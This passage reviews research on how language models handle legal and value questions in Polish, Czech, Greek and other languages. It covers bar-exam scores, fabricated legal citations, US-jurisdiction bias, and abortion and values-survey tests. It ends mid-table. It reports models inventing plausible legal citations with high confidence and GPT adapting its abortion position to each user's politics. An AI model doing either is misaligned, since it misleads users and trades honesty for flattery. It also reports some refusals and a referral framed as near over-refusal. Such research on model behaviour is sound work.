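Models did much better on Greek law, in a test that gave them more help. *GreekBarBench* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) collects 310 questions from Greek bar exams held between 2015 and 2024. The questions cover civil, criminal, commercial and public law, and the rules for lawyers. In a typical case, a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient's face with acid from a mislabelled bottle, and the candidate must explain who is liable.

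Candidates may consult the statutes during the exam, so the researchers gave each model the facts, the question and whole chapters of the relevant codes, on average about 62,000 tokens. The model had to write an answer in Greek and cite the facts and articles it relied on. GPT-4.1 mini scored each answer's use of facts, cited articles and legal analysis from 1 to 10, and the final score was the average of the three.

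| Model or group | Average score (pass mark 6) |
|---|---|
| Top 5% of human candidates | 8.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.32 |
| Average human candidate | 7.78 |
| OpenAI o1 | 7.77 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.71 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 6.33 |
| Krikri, 8 billion parameters | 6.24 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 5.51 |

Of the 13 models, only GPT-4.1 nano and the smallest Gemma failed. Krikri, which has extra pretraining in Greek, nearly matched a Gemma model more than three times its size.

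Chlapanis and colleagues checked the grader more thoroughly than most researchers do. Two Greek lawyers scored several models' answers to 87 questions. They also highlighted the passages in the official solutions that a good answer had to cover, and the grader received these highlights.

To compare the grader with the lawyers, the researchers used a measure called soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of models, they calculated a p-value for the claim that one was better than the other, once from the lawyers' scores and once from the grader's. The measure is the average over all pairs of

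1 − |p(lawyers) − p(grader)|

so 1 means that both were equally sure about every comparison. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.72 with simple instructions and 0.86 with the highlights. The two lawyers scored 0.85 against each other.

The highlights therefore made the grader about as good as a lawyer at ranking models. But the calculation uses only the gaps between models, so a grader that gave every answer two extra points could still score 1. Such an error would skew the comparison with human candidates, whose marks came from the official exam committee.

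When the lawyers marked the 2024 exam, every model they assessed scored below the average candidate. The highest scores were 7.55 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.52 for o1. The lawyers did not assess Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4.1, so the finding that the best models beat the average candidate depends on the model grader's scores.

The Greek and Polish results are hard to compare because the model was always given the right chapters in the Greek test and only had to pick out the articles, while in the Polish exam it had to find the law first. Ordinary chatbot use is usually closer to the Polish exam, unless the chatbot searches the web and finds the current statute.

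Czech law seems to have no published exam test of this kind, so the best evidence for Czech is Ovcharov's sorting tasks.

### The same question in two languages

The most direct way to test legal advice would be to ask a model the same citizen's question in English and in Polish, Czech or Greek, naming the country each time. No published study appears to have done this. Existing studies mostly vary the country and keep the language fixed, or vary the language without naming a country. *Place Matters* (2025), for example, sets the same legal situations in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, but only in English.

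The closest design comes from a Saudi study, *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026). It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 Super on 120 questions about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Saudi data protection law, each posed in Arabic and in English. Every question named the law. Some were about which article covers a topic, and others were about rules that don't exist, to test whether the model would make up an article. The models could always answer that no such article exists or that they were unsure.

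When asked which article covers a topic, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR but only 7% to 40% for the Saudi law. The language of the question made much less difference. Across all questions, Nemotron scored 63% in English and 58% in Arabic, while GPT-OSS scored 55% in English and 64% in Arabic. Gemini scored 76% in English and 65% in Arabic, but because of usage limits it answered only 55 of 240 prompts, too few to show a difference.

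The models also rated their confidence above 80% for about nine in ten of the citations they made up. The false citations looked plausible, since 40% of the wrong article numbers on answerable Saudi questions were within three of the right one.

If Polish law resembles Saudi law in this respect, asking in English will not get a better answer about an obscure Polish statute, because the model doesn't know the statute in any language. This is a guess based on a different language and legal system. A model could also be equally accurate in both languages overall but answer the same question differently in each, as with the contract clauses in Polish and English. Alrajeh's design would be easy to adapt by asking questions about the GDPR and the Polish Civil Code in both Polish and English.

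### The wrong country's law

A model can also mislead users by accurately describing the law of the wrong country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a Canadian press report that accountants had to correct AI advice that applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers.

One experiment tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek, on 60 short prompts, each in English and Chinese. The prompts covered topics such as tax, labour rights and health care, and none named a country. A researcher then noted which country's system each reply described, without knowing which model had written it.

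With no extra instructions, the four American models described the US system in 29% of their English replies, and most of the rest compared several countries or stayed general. In Chinese, the same models described China's system in 43% of replies and the US system in less than 1%. When the researchers told all seven models to give a single best answer, 74.5% of replies in English assumed the US and 53.3% of replies in Chinese assumed China. Every model, American or Chinese, showed this pattern.

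The prompts were bare phrases, such as "Legal protections against discrimination". Real users often give clues about where they live, so these figures probably overstate how often models pick the wrong country in real conversations.

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, tested more languages. They asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age or the end of the tax year, in 12 languages. None of the 12 was Polish, Czech or Greek. Some countries share the US answer, so the researchers subtracted the share of US answers that would be correct anyway:

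US bias = observed share − expected share = 0.50 − 0.26 = 0.24

On average, US answers appeared in half of the replies in languages other than English, almost twice as often as they should have. In 17.5% of replies, the model added the American answer to the correct local one, and in 6.5% it gave the American answer instead. Models showed more US bias with post-training than without it.

Wang and Suresh found almost no American answers in Chinese. This may be partly because they recorded only the main country in each reply, while Mor-Lan and colleagues counted every US answer, even one that followed the local answer. The amount of text about a country may also matter, since models are trained on far more Chinese text about Chinese institutions than Czech text about Czech ones. But hardly anyone outside Czechia writes in Czech, so the language is a strong clue to the country. Only a test in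 Czech could show which effect is stronger.

Mor-Lan and colleagues found that when several countries share a language, models favoured the countries with larger populations. Asked questions in French, models gave answers about France more often than about Haiti or Mali. If the same is true of Greek, a Cypriot who asks a legal question in Greek without mentioning Cyprus will often get an answer based on the law of Greece.

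Naming the country should prevent most of these errors, but perhaps not all. *CrossLex* treats confusion between jurisdictions as a standard way for models to fail, and uses it to write wrong options for its multiple-choice questions on Chinese, Californian and German law. A Polish version could offer the Czech or German rule as a wrong option and count how often a model chooses it in each language.

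### One question, several ways to differ

Suppose a Polish woman who lives and works in Prague loses her job. She asks a chatbot in Polish how long she can receive unemployment benefit in Czechia. A researcher then asks the same chatbot the same question in Czech and in English.

The Polish reply might give the period under Polish law, which would be an error because the question names Czechia. The English reply might give the Czech period and add a remark about the United States, which would be unnecessary but not wrong.

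All three replies might describe Czech law and still differ because the law has changed. If English pages about Czech benefits are older than the Czech ones, the model may have learned the previous rule from the English pages. Researchers can detect this only with an answer key that records when each rule applied.

If the period depends on the claimant's age, one reply might list every age group and another only the basic period. The replies would not contradict each other, but the shorter one could mislead an older worker. Another reply might give no period and refer the claimant to the employment office. If the model answers in the other two languages, this referral is closer to an over-refusal than to an error of law.

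The replies might agree on the period but cite different articles, in which case at least one citation is probably wrong. A researcher who compares only the periods could easily miss this.

Some differences would come from the model's ordinary inconsistency or from scoring errors, rather than from the use of Polish, Czech or English. For example, software that compares words would treat "pięć miesięcy" and "five months" as different answers, although they mean the same thing.

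If the woman doesn't name the country, the best reply would be to ask where she worked. The model is less likely to ask if the app tells it to give one direct answer. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model that has to guess name the country at the start of its reply, so she would at least notice if the answer was about Poland.

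## Statements about abortion in Polish, Swedish and English

Researchers can test whether a model's judgment of a woman who has an abortion changes with the language, even though no statute settles whether she has done wrong. In *Is ChatGPT conservative or liberal?*, Walker and Timoneda (2025) did this by having OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 finish a sentence about abortion in Polish, Swedish and English.

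The two political scientists, from Purdue University in the United States, expected more conservative replies in Polish than in Swedish because Poles are more conservative about abortion than Swedes and most text in each language comes from one country. Both models were out of date when the paper appeared in December 2025.

### One sentence, 500 times

The English prompt was "A woman who has an abortion is". The researchers sent it to each model 500 times in each language, starting afresh each time, and collected 3,000 replies. Human coders marked each reply as liberal or not. They counted a reply that the woman is in charge of her own body as liberal, but not "guilty of murder" or a neutral reply such as "more than twice as likely to visit a doctor".

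| Liberal replies out of 500 | Polish | Swedish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 109 (21.8%) | 147 (29.4%) | 129 (25.8%) |
| GPT-4 | 161 (32.2%) | 213 (42.6%) | 448 (89.6%) |

Both models gave liberal replies more often in Swedish than in Polish. The gap was 7.6 points for GPT-3.5 (margin of error about 5) and 10.4 points for GPT-4 (about 6), so neither is likely to be due to chance. GPT-3.5's English figure lies between the other two, which the researchers take as a sign that American opinion lies between Polish and Swedish opinion. But the English figure is only about 4 points from each, and gaps that small could easily be due to chance.

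The researchers found that GPT-3.5 more often used words like "murderer" and "monster" in Polish, and phrases like "allowed to choose" in Swedish. With only two categories, the counts don't show how many of the 391 non-liberal Polish replies condemned the woman and how many were neutral. Most of GPT-4's non-liberal replies were much more neutral than GPT-3.5's, so the 68% of its Polish replies that were non-liberal were not all hostile to abortion.

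The coding seems reliable. One researcher recoded a tenth of the replies and agreed with the research assistant on 91% of them, ranging from 86% to 100% across languages and models. If both coders called about 40% of replies liberal, as in the full set, they would agree on 52% by chance, and kappa would be about 0.81.

### The jump in English

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the share of liberal replies rose by 10 points in Polish, 13 in Swedish and 64 in English. As a result, the newer model was much less consistent between English and Polish. If someone takes one reply in each language at random, the chance that both fall in the same category is

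(liberal in Polish × liberal in English) + (not liberal in Polish × not liberal in English)

For GPT-3.5, agreement between the languages is 0.218 × 0.258 + 0.782 × 0.742 ≈ 0.64. Repeat agreement, averaged over the two languages, is also about 0.64, so language made almost no difference. For GPT-4, agreement between the languages is 0.322 × 0.896 + 0.678 × 0.104 ≈ 0.36, while average repeat agreement is about 0.69, so the change of language lowered agreement by about 33 percentage points.

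Walker and Timoneda attribute the change to OpenAI's "filtering", by which they mainly mean reinforcement learning after pretraining. The jump was concentrated in English, which suggests that most of OpenAI's post-training on such topics was in English and only part of its effect carried over to Polish and Swedish. This would not be unusual, since even EuroLLM's post-training collection was 60% English.

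The researchers go further and write that only filtering can explain the difference. That is too strong, because GPT-4 was also a larger model with newer pretraining data. There is also evidence that English post-training can carry over well to other languages. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) describes training models towards political positions using only English data. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) report in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* that this shifted the models' answers almost equally in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Transfer to Polish may be weaker, but Swedish is closely related to English, and GPT-4's Swedish replies also changed little.

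### Why the published probabilities are too high

The paper's graphs show probabilities from a statistical model rather than the raw shares. For GPT-3.5 in Polish, the probability of a liberal reply is 0.434, about twice the raw share of 0.218. The news site Notes from Poland (2025) repeated the claim that GPT-3.5 was 23% more likely to give a liberal reply in Swedish than in Polish, which is based on these probabilities (0.534 / 0.434 = 1.23). The difference is 35% in the raw counts (147 / 109 = 1.35).

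The statistical model works with log-odds. For a probability p,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

It adds an intercept, which is the same for every reply, to terms for the language and the GPT version. Converting the total back into a probability should give a figure close to the raw share. An earlier version of the paper, Walker and Timoneda (2024), in *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models through linguistic variation*, gives the intercept as −1.011. The published probabilities are what one would get by leaving it out. Putting it back for two of the six cells gives:

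- Polish, GPT-3.5: ln(0.434 / 0.566) = −0.266. Adding −1.011 gives −1.277, which converts to 0.218. The raw share is 0.218.
- Swedish, GPT-4: ln(0.670 / 0.330) = 0.708. Adding −1.011 gives −0.303, which converts to 0.425. The raw share is 0.426.

The other four cells also come within 0.2 percentage points of their raw shares. The omission is inferred from the published numbers, but all six cells are very unlikely to match by coincidence.

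Including the missing intercept would shift every log-odds figure equally, so the order of the languages would stay the same, but the probabilities would change a lot. GPT-4 gave liberal replies in Polish in about a third of cases, while the published probability is 57%, so the raw shares are the better guide to how often it gave such replies.

### Catalan independence

The researchers repeated the experiment with the unfinished sentence "The independence of Catalonia will be", in Catalan and Spanish. Out of 500 replies in each language, GPT-3.5 gave 64 against independence in Catalan and 169 in Spanish. GPT-4 gave 14 in Catalan and 84 in Spanish. The direction of the difference again matched public opinion, since Catalan speakers support independence more than Spanish speakers do.

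GPT-4's replies are weaker evidence here than the sample size suggests. The researchers counted 276 repeated answers in Catalan and 357 in Spanish, but none on abortion.

The coding also mixes law with values. In Spanish, 84 of GPT-4's replies stated that the decision belongs to the Spanish government alone, and the coders marked 84 replies, probably the same ones, as opposed to independence. But who can legally decide is a question of constitutional law, and a supporter of independence could give the same answer. GPT-4 may have described the law more often in Spanish than in Catalan, rather than expressed a different opinion.

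### Left and right labels for translated tweets

In the second task, the models labelled other people's statements. The researchers took 377 tweets by members of the US Congress, 160 about economics and 217 about health and safety, and translated them into Polish and Swedish with Google Translate. The models had to give each tweet one of seven labels, from extreme left to extreme right, with "no bias" in the middle. The researchers counted the three left labels as liberal and everything else as not liberal.

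| Topic and model | Polish, left label | Swedish, left label | Odds in Swedish relative to Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, GPT-3.5 | 0.588 | 0.796 | 2.7 times |
| Economics, GPT-4 | 0.413 | 0.689 | 3.1 times |
| Health, GPT-3.5 | 0.635 | 0.830 | 2.8 times |
| Health, GPT-4 | 0.367 | 0.737 | 4.8 times |

The first two columns of figures are the paper's fitted probabilities, which probably also lack the intercept. Polish is the reference language in the statistical model, so without an intercept its log-odds would depend only on the GPT version. The terms for the two versions are almost equal and opposite, so each pair of Polish probabilities would add up to about 1, as they do for economics (0.588 + 0.413 = 1.001) and health (0.635 + 0.367 = 1.002). The paper gives no raw counts for this task, so the true levels are uncertain.

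The last column avoids this problem because it is a ratio of odds, in which a missing intercept cancels out. The odds of a left label (its probability divided by the probability of any other label) were roughly three to five times as high in Swedish as in Polish. GPT-4 used left labels less often than GPT-3.5 in both languages, so the newer model did not move to the left on every task.

Differences between the instructions in each language could have produced some of this gap. The Polish prompt uses *ćwiergotanie*, a word for the chirping of birds, to mean the tweet. The Swedish prompt contains a similar mistake, *kvittra* ("to chirp"), but also uses the ordinary word for a tweet.

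The Polish prompt also uses two names for the neutral label. It is *bez stronniczości* ("without partiality") in the list of options but *brak uprzedzeń* ("no prejudice") in the last sentence, where the model is told what to return. The Swedish prompt uses the same term both times. If this inconsistency made GPT choose a neutral label more often in Polish, the share of left labels would fall without any change in GPT's political leaning.

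The order of the labels may matter more. The Swedish list starts with the extreme left and the Polish list with the extreme right, so a model that tends to pick early options would produce the gap the researchers found. Order effects are a known problem in such tests. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, a critique of an earlier study, reports that the study's result flipped when the model had to give the average Republican's and Democrat's positions in the opposite order.

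Even with perfect prompts, the labels would be an unclear measure of a model's values. The researchers treat more left labels as a sign of a more liberal model, but a conservative reader is more likely than a liberal one to find a Democrat's tweet about health care left-wing. Many American politicians are on the right by Swedish standards, so a model that had absorbed Swedish views might use fewer left labels in Swedish.

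### From national opinion to model output

The researchers' explanation is that people in Poland hold more conservative views on abortion than people in Sweden, their writing carries those views into the pretraining data, and the model reproduces the average view in each language. This assumes that the data mostly reflects majority opinion in each country, which the researchers argue is more plausible because the model's output matches that opinion.

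The difference between GPT-3.5's Polish and Swedish replies matches public opinion only in direction. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey cited by Notes from Poland, 36% of Poles and 4% of Swedes said that abortion should be illegal, the highest and lowest figures among ten European countries. Most Poles did not hold that view, so a model that repeated the majority opinion would be unlikely to call the woman a murderer. The 32-point gap in opinion is also about four times the gap in GPT-3.5's replies. With only one pair of countries, almost any cause of a difference between the Polish and Swedish replies had an even chance of producing it in the expected direction.

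Online text about abortion also doesn't represent the public as a whole, because campaigners, churches and newspapers write far more about it than most citizens do. Poland has a restrictive abortion law and a long political fight over it, so Polish text may often connect abortion with crime even when the writer wants to change the law. On this explanation, the difference between the languages still comes from the training data, but it doesn't reflect average opinion.

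Differences in the wording of the prompts are another possible cause. The Polish prompt, *Kobieta która dokonała aborcji jest*, uses the past tense, and its verb *dokonać* ("to carry out") is common in descriptions of crimes as well as in neutral formal writing. The Swedish prompt, *En kvinna som gör abort är det*, uses the present tense and ends with an extra word meaning "it" or "that".

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such details can matter. The researchers had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages, including Greek but not Polish. On each topic, each model wrote passages for one side, against it and neutral. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between that model's passages for and against.

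The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. But 88% of all the variation occurred within the same combination of model, language and topic, mainly because the prompts were worded differently. Swapping one word for a near-synonym moved the neutral passages by 0.163 units on the study's scale, compared with 0.284 for changing the language. The 500 repetitions in the abortion test give a precise result for one wording in each language, but they can't show whether the result would hold for another wording.

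Amayuelas and colleagues also checked whether the pattern across languages followed national cultural values, and found no match beyond chance. This counts against a general rule that models reproduce the opinions of each language's speakers, but the study did not cover abortion, which could be an exception.

Other evidence suggests that wording probably doesn't explain all the differences between languages. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social axis. They used the official English, Spanish and French versions, then replaced the Spanish and French ones with new machine translations. Of the 13 clear differences between languages, 12 remained clear and in the same direction.

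### What newer models do

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the abortion test in Polish on a current model. The closest evidence comes from studies that used questionnaires, other languages or other questions about abortion.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared three generations of OpenAI models. On economic questions, GPT-3.5 was 4.8 points further to the right in French than in English, on a scale from −10 to 10, and on social questions it was 4.2 points more authoritarian. GPT-5.2 was 1.7 points further to the left in French and 0.8 points more libertarian, so the effect of language had shrunk and changed direction. If the effect of Polish changed in the same way, the old finding would have little bearing on today's models, but the study included no smaller European languages.

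In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass to seven open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Aya Expanse families in 14 languages, including Polish and Czech, with 11 wordings of the instructions. Larger models generally gave more left-wing and libertarian answers, and English was among the languages with the strongest shift. Polish, Slovenian, Turkish and Persian, but not Czech, were exceptions, where models either resisted the shift or moved towards the centre or the authoritarian right.

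This fits the contrast between English and Polish in GPT-4, and the varied instructions make it less likely that one odd phrase caused the result. Larger models were not more consistent. Of the 91 language pairs, 28 differed clearly on the social axis in the smaller Aya model and 53 in the larger one.

In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) found little difference between Polish and English in a DeepSeek model. Its average score on the same questionnaire was −1.31 in Polish and −1.10 in English, with overlapping margins of error. But this score measures how strongly the model agreed or disagreed with the statements, some left-wing and others right-wing, so the model could have the same average in two languages even if its answers were politically quite different.

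An informal test from March 2026 had two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and its mini version) and two Anthropic models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) score abortion and other sensitive topics from 0 to 100 for "how important and positive they are for society". Each model scored each topic 20 times each in English, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Scores for abortion, homosexuality and premarital sex were generally lower in Arabic, while those for religion, Islam and Christianity were generally higher. Scores for democracy, free speech and gender equality varied less between languages.

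The scores did not always match what people might expect from a country where the language is spoken. For example, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored homosexuality relatively high in Chinese. Sonnet 4.6 scored nearly everything between 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times. Scores varied more between languages for the two larger models (average standard deviations of 6.0 and 6.9 points) than for the smaller ones (4.2 each), but this difference could be due to chance.

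The test shows that newer models can still score abortion differently depending on the language. It provides little evidence about Polish, because English was the only European language tested. Its question also combines importance with positivity, although a person may consider abortion an important issue without viewing it positively. The test used one translation per language, and a single number can't show whether a low score reflects moral disapproval or the view that abortion is a sad necessity.

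Recent models also differ in how they react to language. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports that Claude gave more collectivist advice when users wrote in their native language, whereas Gemini gave more individualist advice. GPT-5.4 responded to the country the user named, whatever the language. In an experiment for The Argument, Kelsey Piper found that models tended to express liberal values even in languages whose typical speakers don't share them.

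Current chatbots may also decline to judge abortion. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) followed up the earlier work by testing six systems in 7,500 conversations on five topics, including abortion. Timoneda varied the user's politics rather than the language. Scripted users revealed their views in small talk, asked for the system's position and pressed twice for a direct answer.

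On abortion, GPT answered and adapted its position to each user, while Google's Gemma refused to answer any user. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no one else. Grok adapted to conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. If a system that adapts to its users infers from a user's Polish that they are conservative, it could give more conservative replies in Polish even if its training data had no conservative slant, though the experiment did not test this.

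A useful repeat in Polish would therefore count approval, condemnation, neutral replies and refusals separately. It would also use several wordings by native speakers, because a single verb can change the tone of the question. It should include a direct question as well as the unfinished sentence. A model that completes the sentence with "a murderer" may be reproducing patterns in its training text, but a user who asks for its opinion is more likely to take the reply as a considered judgment.

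## European values surveys put to models in many languages

Large surveys have asked people across Europe the same questions about work, family and morality for many years. Human translators have put the questions into dozens of languages, and the results show how people in each country answered. Researchers can ask a model the same questions to check whether its answers agree across languages and, where they don't, whether the differences follow local opinion.

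*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) put 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and other models, and found the models relatively consistent. But it tested them only in English, German, Chinese and Japanese.

### Twenty-four questions in eight languages

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, took their questions from the European Values Study, a survey of beliefs and values across Europe. They used the official versions in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, but had none in Polish or Greek. They call a model a "polyglot" if it gives the same answer in every language, and a "multitude" if it behaves like several models, each with its own values.

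The researchers matched 142 questions across the eight languages and tested the 24 that have five answer options, most of which run from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". To measure the effects of option order and other formatting, they put the options in all 120 possible orders, labelled them with one of two types of symbol, and ended the prompt with a space, a new line or neither. This made 720 versions of each question per language, or 5,760 across all eight languages.

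The researchers counted the option symbol, out of five, that a model gave the highest probability as the next token as its answer, instead of having it write a reply. A model always gives the same answer to the same prompt with this method, so any effect of language should be compared with how much the model's answers vary with the format.

Most of the 32 open models failed a first round of ten questions, in which the researchers calculated how often each model gave its most common answer. A model choosing at random would score 20%, and only seven models exceeded 40%. EuroLLM-9B, built for all the official EU languages, scored 25%. Google's much larger Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters, scored the same, which suggests that the method may be partly responsible for the low scores, since a model can understand a question and still be unlikely to begin its reply with a bare letter.

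Post-training made answers much more consistent. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave its most common answer 28% of the time without post-training and 63% of the time with it. Without post-training, the order of the options affected its answers far more than the language did.

The seven most consistent models, all of which had been through post-training, then answered the other 14 questions. The table covers all 24.

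| Model (parameters) | Most common answer, five options | Most common answer, three groups | Language pairs with the same main answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 59% | 77% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 59% | 73% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 51% | 64% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 45% | 70% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 44% | 69% | 68% |
| Mistral Nemo (12 billion) | 41% | 65% | 67% |
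| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 40% | 66% | 69% |

The three groups are agree, neutral and disagree. Random choices would score about 40% on this measure, since two of the five options count as agreement.

The last column is closest to cross-lingual consistency as defined here. It does not appear in the paper but follows from its counts of each model's main answer, meaning the most common of the three groups in a given language. If a model mainly agrees in *a* languages, is neutral in *n* and disagrees in *d*, the share of language pairs that match is

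[a(a − 1) + n(n − 1) + d(d − 1)] / (8 × 7)

The larger Llama model agreed in two languages that work should always come first, was neutral in three and disagreed in three. This gives (2 + 6 + 6) / 56 = 25% for that question, while the model's average over all 24 questions is 83%. Some mismatches may be due to format rather than language, because a main answer can lead by only a narrow margin.

### Agreement about discrimination, disagreement about work

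The averages hide large differences between questions. Seven models and eight languages make 56 main answers per question.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Information from language (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men have more right to scarce jobs than women | 0 | 0 | 56 | 0.12 |
| Same-sex couples are as good parents as others | 55 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| I would give part of my income to prevent pollution | 55 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 |
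| You need a job to develop your talents fully | 31 | 16 | 9 | 0.56 |
| Adult children have the main duty to care for a sick parent | 34 | 12 | 10 | 0.43 |
| Work should always come before spare time | 12 | 12 | 32 | 0.39 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 8 | 18 | 30 | 0.38 |

Every model, in every language, rejected the statement that men have more right to a job than women. The smallest Qwen model agreed in three languages that people need a job to develop their talents, was neutral in two and disagreed in three. The paper doesn't list the languages behind these counts, so they don't show how any model answered in Czech.

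The last column shows how much easier it is to predict a model's answer once the language is known, averaged over the seven models. The measure is called mutual information:

information = H(answer) − H(answer, given the language)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each answer. If a model always agreed in four languages and always disagreed in the other four, the entropy of its answers would be 1 bit across all eight languages and 0 within each language, so knowing the language would provide 1 bit of information. With three groups of answers, the maximum is about 1.58 bits.

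Across all 24 questions, with the five options kept separate, knowing the language removed between 11% and 20% of the uncertainty about a model's answer. Labat and colleagues conclude that language was more informative than any change of format. For the order of the options, this holds for all seven models only after a standard correction for small groups, which look more distinctive by chance. Each order covers only 48 prompts, compared with 720 for each language, so the correction lowers the figure for order by about 0.06 bits and the figure for language by almost nothing. Without it, order was slightly more informative than language for four of the models.

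The researchers suggest that post-training explains why some questions get the same answer everywhere. Developers train models to avoid causing harm, and their guidelines often cover discrimination and the environment but contain little about work ethic or family duties. This explanation fits the table, but the answers to another question are evidence against it. Asked whether employers should favour their own nationals over immigrants when jobs are scarce, the larger Llama model agreed in seven of the eight languages and the largest Qwen model disagreed in seven.

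The versions of the immigration question are also not equivalent, because the English one refers to British people and the others refer to people of their own country. A model that answers differently in Czech and English may be responding to the nationality rather than the language.

Two models can each be consistent across languages and still disagree with each other. The larger Llama model agreed in all eight languages that it is humiliating to receive money without working for it, while the smallest Qwen model disagreed in seven. In such cases, the answer a user gets depends more on the choice of chatbot than on the language.

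All seven models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current chatbots. The questions were also written for people. A model has no income to give up, so its stated willingness to pay for cleaner air is weak evidence of its values.

### Small differences in newer chatbots

Written replies may reveal differences that a choice between five options does not. Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, used 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, which covers similar topics to the European Values Study in countries around the world. Some came directly from the survey, and others were requests for advice. Human translators translated them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Piper asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times in each of these languages and in English, which produced 810 replies in total.

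Most answers hardly changed between languages. When a user wrote that her husband had hit her for the first time, every model in every language told her that it was not her fault and suggested a helpline or support organisation. When a parent who disapproved of homosexuality asked how to respond to a gay son, ChatGPT recommended acceptance each time.

When a user asked in English about joining a protest that their sister considered dangerous, DeepSeek helped the user reassure her. In Chinese, it also tried to talk the user out of going. ChatGPT showed no such difference, so the cause is probably DeepSeek's training rather than the Chinese language.

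The other exception was a question about which qualities children should learn. ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese, and tolerance and respect first in English. DeepSeek consistently put tolerance and respect first in Chinese, which suggests that the difference in ChatGPT's answers is not an effect of Chinese culture. Piper warns against cultural explanations for what is often random variation.

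With only three repeats, the warning is justified. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time in every language. For any two languages, the chance that all three repeats give one answer in the first language and the opposite answer in the second is 2 × (1/8) × (1/8), or about 3%. Six languages make 15 pairs, so two such questions would produce about one false contrast on average.

Piper's results are more recent than those of Labat and colleagues and closer to what users see. However, she judged the replies mostly by reading them and tested no smaller European languages. She also noticed that Claude reasoned in English before replying in another language. If other models do the same, this could explain why their answers differed so little.

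### Do the differences follow local opinion?

The abortion experiment covered too few countries to show whether a model's answers follow local opinion. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared the answers of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2024, with opinion in many countries.

The researchers used 13 questions that appear in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Each asks whether an action, such as cheating on taxes or having an abortion, can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). For each country, they asked the questions ten times in each language of the national survey, averaged the replies, and weighted each language by its share of the survey's questionnaires. Poland's scores come entirely from Polish, Greece's from Greek, and Czechia's almost entirely from Czech. Cyprus's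 scores are weighted half to Greek and half to Turkish.

To compare two languages or two countries, the researchers calculated a distance:

distance = √(sum of squared differences / number of questions)

Suppose a model scores three actions 2, 6 and 4 in one language and 3, 6 and 7 in another. The differences are 1, 0 and 3, so the distance is √((1 + 0 + 9) / 3) ≈ 1.8. Squaring makes one large difference count for more than several small ones.

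Part of any distance between languages comes from ordinary variation in a model's replies. If single replies typically vary by about 1 point around their average, two averages of ten replies will typically differ by about 0.45 points even when the language has no effect. The paper gives no baseline for this chance difference, but it reports substantial variation between languages. The languages did not group by family, as they might if similar grammar or vocabulary produced similar answers.

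The researchers compared the model's scores with national opinion and found the closest match in English-speaking and Western European countries. They measured the match partly with correlation, which can be high even if the prompt's language has no effect on a model's answers, because people almost everywhere find divorce easier to justify than taking a bribe. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), a study of models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, found that the correlations between different countries' opinions were all positive and mostly between 0.7 and 0.95. A high correlation with Greek opinion would therefore be weak evidence that a model had learned Greek values from Greek text.

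Vicario and colleagues also compared the distances between countries in the survey with those in the model's answers. They divided the countries into WEIRD ones (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and the rest. The two groups were closer together in the model's answers than in the survey, while countries within the same group were slightly further apart unless they shared a language. The researchers conclude that the model reduces the moral differences between Western and other countries.

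Random differences between languages would produce the same pattern. Suppose Western countries are 1 point from each other in the survey and 3 points from the rest, while the model's answers differ by about 1.5 points between any two languages because of chance differences in wording. In the model's answers, the distance between the groups would shrink from 3 to 1.5, and the distance within the Western group would grow from 1 to 1.5. Countries that share a language would get almost identical scores. The distances alone therefore can't show whether the model has absorbed Western values or merely fails to track anyone's.

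### Results in four moral domains

The model's scores are more informative than the distances. The researchers sorted the 13 actions into four domains by how the gap between the model and public opinion varied across countries.

| Domain | Actions | The model compared with the public |
|---|---|---|
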